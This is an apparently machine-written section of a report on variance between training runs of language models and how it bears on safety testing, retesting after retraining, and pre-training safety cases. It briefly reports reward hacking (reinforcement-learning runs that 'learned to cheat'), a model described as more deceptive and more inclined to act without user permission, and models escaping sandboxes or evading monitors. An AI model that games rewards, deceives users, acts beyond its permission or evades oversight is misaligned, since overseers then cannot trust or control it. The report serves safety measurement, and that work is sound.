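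*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that researchers rarely repeat pretraining comparisons with independent seeds, and cites two studies of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. For comparisons like these, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* recommends attributing a difference in scores to the training recipes only if it exceeds 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2).

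In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, a single model's non-refusal rate had a standard error of 3.44 points, so the threshold would be 9.5 points. Comparisons using one model per recipe ranked the two recipes in the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time. This error rate was 45 percent for recipes less than 1 point apart and under 1 percent for those at least 8 points apart.

With three base models per recipe and one post-training seed each, the standard error falls to 1.99 points. If scores are normally distributed, the chance of ranking two recipes in the wrong order is Φ(−Δ/(s√2)), where Δ is the true difference between them, s is the standard error for each recipe, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Training three base models per recipe instead of one lowers this chance from 15 to 4 percent when the true difference is 5 points, but only from 34 to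 24 percent when it is 2 points.

Ranking two recipes in the wrong order matters less to a developer who only wants to pick the better one, because mistakes are most common when the recipes are nearly equal. Ning and colleagues calculate the expected loss by multiplying the chance of a wrong choice by the true difference between the recipes. With a standard error of 3.44 points, this loss is at most about 0.8 points, whatever the true difference. A developer may accept that loss when choosing a recipe, but a published claim that one recipe is safer needs stronger evidence.

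Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated how much stronger. Researchers in medical imaging usually compare two models with a standard error that covers only the choice of test images. Sanchez and colleagues added the variance between seeds:

SE² = SE²_test + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds for methods A and B. In their simulations, with both at 1 point, the observed difference had to exceed 3 points before the chance that the worse method had come out ahead fell below 5 percent. A difference of 1 point was unreliable however large the test set. By the formula, even a perfect test would leave that chance at about 24 percent.

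They took the 1-point figure from studies that tested models on 16 to 188 cases. They expect less variation on larger test sets, so 3 points may be too strict. A developer who is only choosing between two finished checkpoints can leave out the seed terms, which are needed for claims about training methods.

Comparing the best run of each recipe is misleading because it favours the recipe with more variable results. Suppose two recipes both have an average failure rate of 5 percent, with between-run standard deviations of 1 and 3 percentage points. The safest of five runs will have a failure rate of about 3.8 percent for the steadier recipe and 1.5 percent for the other. Similarly, when Nguyen and colleagues tested two protective methods, a single lucky run made one look far better than the other.

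Ning and colleagues measured this kind of selection effect. They had AI agents write several programs for each of a set of machine-learning ideas and picked the program with the highest score. On new test data, the selected programs improved accuracy by 0.48 points in one set-up and 0.80 in another, but freshly written programs for the same ideas improved it by only 0.10 and 0.35. Most of the gap came from a few tasks. A developer can reasonably release the safest of several runs, but should test that run again on fresh answers. The score it was chosen on understates the recipe's failures.

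### Adding post-training seeds to each base model

Chang and colleagues' experiment was *nested*, meaning that each base model had its own set of post-training runs. With B base models and K post-training seeds for each, the variance of the recipe's average is

σ_base²/B + σ_post²/(BK).

In their data σ_base was 2.7 points and σ_post was 2.1. The table gives the standard error in points.

| Base models | 1 post-training seed each | 2 seeds each | 4 seeds each |
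|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Training with a new post-training seed takes little compute but doesn't show how much pretraining runs differ. With one base model, the standard error stays above 2.7 points however many seeds the developer adds. To reduce the standard error to 1 point, the developer needs 12 base models with one seed each. With fewer than eight base models, no number of seeds is enough.

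Extra post-training seeds can still save compute. Pretraining one of these models took about 745 GPU-hours and post-training it took about 30, for which the allocation formula gives about four seeds per base model. Two base models with four seeds each take 1,730 GPU-hours and give a standard error of 2.07 points. Three base models with one seed each take 2,325 GPU-hours and give a standard error of 1.99 points. The second design uses about a third more compute for almost the same precision. However, the estimated variances are uncertain, and two base models provide very little information about how much base models vary.

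Repeating the stage that takes fewer resources is not always worthwhile. Ning and colleagues ran each program with three training seeds, and between 69 and 83 percent of the programs had the same accuracy with all three. They calculated that one seed per program was best unless writing a program took at least about ten times as many resources as running it.

A developer who plans to keep the base model and repeat only post-training can ignore σ_base. The standard error of the average over future post-training runs is σ_post/√K, or about 1 point with four seeds. However, the developer cannot extend the result to a new pretraining run.

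When two recipes differ only in post-training, the developer should apply both to the same base models. If a base model raises or lowers the failure rate by the same amount under both recipes, its effect cancels in the comparison. With Chang and colleagues' variances and three base models, the difference between the recipes would have a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.8 points if each recipe had its own base models. Reusing pretraining seeds in new pretraining runs would help much less, because Chang and colleagues found that sharing a seed made two runs only slightly more alike.

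### Finding out whether some runs are bad

A developer may worry less about the average than about an occasional run that is much worse. If a fraction q of runs is bad, the chance that R runs are all good is (1 − q)^R. For example, if one run in five is bad, there is a 51 percent chance that three runs will all be good. The table shows how many runs are needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad run.

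| Share of runs that are bad | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |

Five runs were enough to estimate the average in the worked example to within about a point, but there is a 33 percent chance that none of the five would show a problem that affects one run in five.

Each test also needs enough answers to detect a bad run. By the rule of three, 300 answers will usually expose a run that fails 1 percent of the time. But if good runs fail on 0.1 percent, about a quarter of them will also show a failure in 300 answers. The developer can therefore test every run briefly and sample several thousand more answers from those that show a failure. A test that catches only half of the bad runs raises the number of runs needed at q = 1/5 from 14 to 29, so it makes little sense to sample fewer answers when runs are expensive.

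Some bad runs are obvious before any safety test. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* used three seeds for most of its comparisons, and in one setting training diverged with one of them. The paper states that its average for that setting covers only the two remaining runs. Leaving out a failed run makes sense if the developer would never release such a model, but it would be misleading if the same instability could also produce a milder fault that nobody notices.

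### What to report

Readers can only use a result if they know what the researchers repeated, because "seed" can refer to either training or sampling. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), it means the sampling seed. Scores on mathematics tests with only 30 or 40 questions had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across these seeds, with no retraining. *What Broke & Why* warns against planning the number of runs from the variation between checkpoints of one run or between prompts, because neither measures how much a new run would differ.

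A report on repeated runs should state:

- **Which random choices varied**, and at which stage of training. It should also mention differences in hardware or software between the runs.
- **How many runs the developer trained**, including any that failed and the reason for leaving them out.
- **Each run's score**, with the number of prompts and answers behind it. An average hides whether the runs fall into groups.
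- **What the error bars cover**: sampled answers, the choice of prompts, post-training seeds or whole pretraining runs.
- **Which statistic the error bars show.** Three runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points have a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 5.2.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) is a good example of how to report training runs. It lists all three runs of each method, identifies its error bars as standard deviations across training seeds, and notes that one run of each method used four GPUs and the others used two.

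Developers don't have to vary every random choice separately. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each estimate comes from five runs, and the results agree with Summers and Dinneen's. But Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that the sampling of the data and the choice of settings also affected results markedly. Ideally, a researcher would tune the settings afresh for every repetition. In their study, a procedure that used 51 times less compute came closer to that ideal when it varied more sources of randomness.

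The variation between training runs can't be inferred from a single model's error bars, so measuring it requires repeated runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that this variation was about twice that from sampling, so papers with one run per configuration account only for the smaller source. In Madaan and colleagues' ten pretraining runs, the benchmark determined whether the standard deviation across seeds was larger than the standard error for a single model. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the standard deviation was 0.60 points and the standard error was about 0.53. On HellaSwag, which asks models to complete descriptions of everyday events, the figures were 0.21 and 0.47.

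An adequate report on the five invented runs could be two sentences: "We post-trained one base model five times, changing only the order of the examples, and sampled 1,000 answers from each run; the failure rates were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percent, and we excluded no runs. The mean is 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 2.2 to 7.8 that accounts for variation across post-training seeds and sampled answers, but not across pretraining runs or prompts."

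## Deciding which test results still hold after retraining

After retraining a tested model, a developer can keep some of the old results but has to widen the margin on others and measure the rest again. How to treat each result depends on what changed in training and what the test measured. The table assumes that the developer keeps the same prompts, judge and sampling settings. An asterisk marks a precaution based on indirect evidence.

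| What changed | Average failure rate | Worst prompts | Ranking of attacks | Bound on rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same weights and software) | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |
| Post-training repeated with a new seed | Reuse with a wider interval | Reuse | Reuse leads above 10 points, retest closer ones | Test again* |
| Pretraining repeated with a new seed | Reuse with a much wider interval | Test again, starting from the old list | Test again | Test again* |
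| Customer fine-tuning | Test again | Test again* | Test again* | Test again* |
| New reward model | Test again* | Test again* | Test again* | Test again* |

### The evidence behind the table

The two rows for new seeds rest mainly on the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues. When only the post-training seed changed, the most effective prompts worked almost as often on the new model, and when one attack template led another by 10 to 20 points, the order rarely reversed. The average non-refusal rate was less stable. Its standard deviation of 2.1 points across post-training seeds implies that 95 percent of new models would have a rate within about 6 points of the old model's. Repeating pretraining as well widens that margin to nearly 10 points. The models in the experiment failed to refuse about half of the jailbreaks, as scored by the judge, so a developer whose model fails on 2 percent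 of prompts can't apply these margins directly.

Those models were trained without reinforcement learning. If post-training includes it, the last row of the table is the safer guide even when the reward model stays the same, because runs of the same reinforcement-learning recipe can differ in whether they learn to cheat. Seven of the ten *hacktrace* runs learned to cheat. Every entry in that row has an asterisk because the evidence on reward models concerns the quality of summaries and replies.

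There is direct evidence that the old average can be misleading after customer fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama that both had perfect scores beforehand, and the two ended 26 points apart. The old jailbreak list is still an easy first test of a fine-tuned model, but a good result is weak evidence of safety because the model may have new weak points.

An upper bound on the rate of rare failures is the test result least likely to hold after retraining, because finding no failures in one model may put almost no limit on the failure rate of the next. A developer who has already found no failures in several models trained with the same recipe can use those results to state a weaker bound for the recipe.

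Most retraining also changes some data or settings. The entry for the repeated stage then describes only the minimum that may have changed, because a repaired data file or a new learning rate could shift the average further.

### Predicting the next run from five

The five invented runs, with failure rates of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percent, are a numerical example of "a wider interval". Each run was scored on 1,000 answers. The variance of the scores was 5.0 squared percentage points, of which about 4.5 came from real differences between the runs and 0.5 from measurement noise.

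Consider the best run first. It scored 2 percent, but the lowest of five scores probably had some luck in its favour. The usual correction moves the score towards the mean by the share of the variance that is noise:

corrected rate = 5 + (4.5/5.0) × (2 − 5) ≈ 2.3 percent.

The correction is small because the test was long. If the same five scores had come from 100 answers each, nearly all the variance would be noise, and the best run's corrected rate would be about 4.8 percent. Its better score would then be due more to chance in the test than to a safer model.

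A newly trained sibling has no score to correct, so the best forecast is the recipe's mean, 5 percent. The forecast has two sources of error: the sibling will differ from the recipe's true mean, and five runs locate that mean only roughly. An approximate 95 percent interval is

5 ± 2.78 × √(4.5 + 5.0/5) = 5 ± 6.5.

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because the developer estimated the variance from only five runs. The interval runs from 0 to about 11.5 percent, cut off at 0 because a failure rate can't be negative. The interval for the recipe's mean is much narrower, at 2.2 to 7.8 percent, and a developer who published it as a forecast for the next model would understate the uncertainty. If the release limit were 8 percent, about one sibling in seven would exceed it.

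Training more runs helps only to a limited extent. With 20 runs and the same variances, the interval would still be about 0.4 to 9.6 percent, because the siblings truly differ from one another.

The upper end also depends on the assumption that failure rates follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when the lower end falls below zero. If the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve instead, the same five scores give an interval of roughly 1 to 21 percent. Five runs are too few to tell which assumption is right, so a developer for whom a 15 percent failure rate would be a disaster should not treat 11.5 percent as a ceiling.

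### What choosing the best seed achieves

A developer who trains five models and releases the safest one gives users a model with a corrected failure rate of 2.3 percent, instead of the 5 percent expected from a single run. The gain applies only to that set of weights, because the training recipe hasn't changed and the next run still has an expected failure rate of 5 percent. Recording the lucky seed doesn't help, because little of its effect carries over once anything else in training changes.

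Keeping the base model can preserve part of the gain. In the jailbreak experiment, the base model accounted for about 62 percent of the variance within a recipe and the post-training seed for the rest. If a chosen model's true rate is 5 points below its recipe's average, the expected rate is about 3 points below average after another post-training run on the same base, and equal to the average after a new pretraining run. The 3-point figure is rough because both variances are uncertain.

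The developer can also make selection part of the training recipe. In this example, training five models and choosing the safest gives an expected true rate of about 2.6 percent, provided the developer repeats the whole process at every retraining. To report the chosen model's rate fairly, the developer needs to measure it on answers that weren't used to choose the model. Chang and colleagues separated their data this way when they looked for each model's worst prompts. They chose the prompts using half of the answers and used the other half to measure how often those prompts worked.

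The run that refuses most on one test may do poorly on another. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in stress tests of language models. A seed chosen for its results on jailbreak tests still needs testing for deception and excessive refusals.

### The objection that only the deployed weights matter

Users interact only with the released model. If a developer tests those exact weights, why does it matter how models from other runs of the same training process would have behaved?

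For one frozen model, this objection is right. Ten thousand answers from the released weights are better evidence about those weights than any number of sibling runs, which only help to correct a noisy score, for example from 2 percent to 2.3 percent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. A conventional safety case can often rest on a test of the released weights, because those weights exist by the time of deployment.

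The objection fails when the claim is about a training method. A researcher who writes that a new method halves harmful answers is predicting the results of other people's training runs, and the frozen model in the experiment is only one sample of the models the method can produce.

Test results can also fail to carry over from a model to its update. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission. The public account describes only one model of each version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the new training recipe caused the difference or whether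 another run of it would have passed.

OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Those later models can't be credited with GPT-6 Astra's better results, and they won't necessarily have GPT-6.1's faults. In an experiment on small models without reinforcement learning, sharing a base model caused models to fail on the same jailbreaks, but this is weak evidence about whether a frontier agent will stay within its authorised scope.

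### Safety arguments made before a run is finished

Developers make some safety decisions before the final weights exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical capability threshold, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and offers early guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

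A developer can't test weights that don't exist yet, so the argument has to draw on earlier runs, earlier checkpoints of the same run, or safeguards that work even if the model turns out badly. OpenAI's list includes all three. According to thezvi's summary, one item is "prior run analysis", and others are sandboxes that keep the model away from outside systems and monitors that can pause training.

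Variation between sibling runs affects these kinds of evidence to different degrees. A sandbox that blocks all internet access contains a badly behaved model as reliably as a well-behaved one, unless the badly behaved model is better at escaping. A monitor is more affected, because its developers measure how reliably it catches known misbehaviour, and a new run might misbehave differently. Evidence that earlier models were well aligned is affected most. OpenAI appears to weight them in that order. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of alignment.

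In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic would ideally end the argument with a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. For a run that hasn't happened yet, that bound has to include the chance that the run turns out unusually bad. A developer who reuses the figure from one earlier run with clean test results is assuming that this chance is zero.

The review process offers chances to catch this. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines by the journalist 卜, a team member other than the main author looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent. That person could ask how many earlier runs the alignment evidence comes from and how much those runs differed. OpenAI also wants researchers to investigate serious incidents with ablations, which remove one ingredient of training at a time, or with resampling experiments.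 It would also help to repeat the same stretch of training with a new seed, to see whether the fault returns when nothing else changes. If it doesn't, the fault's disappearance after an ablation is only weak evidence that the removed ingredient caused it.

### What readers need from a developer's report

Developers usually describe safety tests of a new model in a *system card* published at release. To apply the decision table, a reader needs to find out from the card whether the base model is new, which post-training stages the developer repeated, how many runs each figure is based on, and whether the developer picked the released model from several candidates.

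According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to revising a model's report if post-training changes its capabilities or new integrations increase risk. But sibling runs can have equal capability scores and still differ in what they refuse, so a developer who watched only capabilities would miss the change. It would be better to run a short safety test on every new set of weights.

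A developer who can't afford to repeat every comparison can repeat the one that matters most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) provides an example from capability research. Most of its results come from single runs, but it includes two more seeds for the 3-billion-parameter configuration on which its conclusions relied most. Average benchmark scores improved by 1.7 to 1.9 points in all three seeds. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit.

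### Whether larger models vary less

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August 2026 the company put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller-scale training. Small runs take little enough compute to repeat, and many developers would like to believe that the variation they find across them is an upper limit for the large run.

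There is some support for this. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' word predictions became more similar across runs again late in training, while the smallest models' never did. But their measure averages over ordinary text, where even tiny models can be consistent. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five runs of a model with only 111 million parameters ended with almost the same validation loss, except at the highest learning rates, where training sometimes became unstable. If loss barely varies even at that size, stable loss in a large model is no evidence that its refusals are stable.

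Studies differ in how much benchmark scores vary between training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy across eight seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the initial weights varied, although scores on one common benchmark were fairly steady. The average score of the 3-billion-parameter baseline in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* varied by only half a point. The second model is larger, but the studies also differ in data, training and tests, so size may not explain the smaller variation.

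For behaviour closer to safety, the trend with model size isn't encouraging. The gap that Chang and colleagues measured between sharing a base model and sharing only a recipe was somewhat smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 300 million, but no smaller at 300 million than at 150 million. Eisenstein and colleagues found that larger reward models disagreed more across fine-tuning seeds. Of the five models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found significant emergent misalignment, DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, differed most between the two seeds.

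*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with about 36 billion parameters, to reason in Greek and repeated one training recipe with three seeds.

| Seed | Accuracy | Missing answer line | Reasoning in Greek | Typical length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 100% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 100% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 100% | 152 words |

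The 7.7-point range in accuracy was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change the researchers had tested. This one check overturned five conclusions they had already written down. One accuracy effect still held, a 6.9-point difference between two training schedules, because it was based on 15 separately trained models. Missing answer lines, where the model never gave its answer in the requested form, varied even more than accuracy.

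The language and length of the reasoning hardly changed. The steady length is better evidence of stability, because the rate of Greek reasoning was already at its maximum and had little room to vary. One plausible explanation is that the fine-tuning data included thousands of examples of Greek reasoning but left the answer format less settled. Refusals might similarly stay steady on the kinds of request that the safety data covers and vary on others.

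This evidence comes from only one model and three seeds, two of which gave nearly the same accuracy. The 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The model routes each token through a few specialised parts, so it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters per token. The researchers leave open whether that routing makes training less repeatable than in a conventional model.

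### Borrowing a variance from smaller runs

A developer who can afford only one large run has to estimate between-run variance from other training runs. The Greek fine-tuning study did this when it applied its 7.7-point range to other models, and it describes this as an assumption, not a measurement.

To borrow a standard deviation from small models, we must first assume that it stays the same on some scale, such as percentage points or log-odds. The non-refusal rates in the jailbreak experiment averaged 53 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.44 points, or 0.14 in log-odds. Suppose a large model fails 2 percent of the time. If the standard deviation stays the same in points, it is 3.44 points, which is larger than the failure rate itself. If it stays the same in log-odds, it is 0.27 points. The first estimate is more than twelve times the second, and we can't tell from the small models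 which is right.

Estimating a large run's variance from smaller runs also assumes that both have the same sources of randomness. Repeating only supervised fine-tuning misses the randomness in reinforcement learning, and starting every run from the same base model misses the randomness in pretraining. An average over many runs also doesn't show how often a run goes badly wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues found mostly consistent training, with a few outliers, in models of up to 410 million parameters. Outliers might be more or less common in a large model.

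One additional post-training run at full size can show that a borrowed standard deviation is far too low. If a borrowed figure of 0.3 points is correct, the true rates of two siblings should differ by more than 0.8 points only about one time in twenty. A difference larger than that, after allowing for measurement noise, is a good reason to drop the borrowed figure. A smaller difference is only mildly reassuring, because even if the standard deviation were 1 point, two siblings would fall within 0.8 points of each other more than 40 percent of the time.
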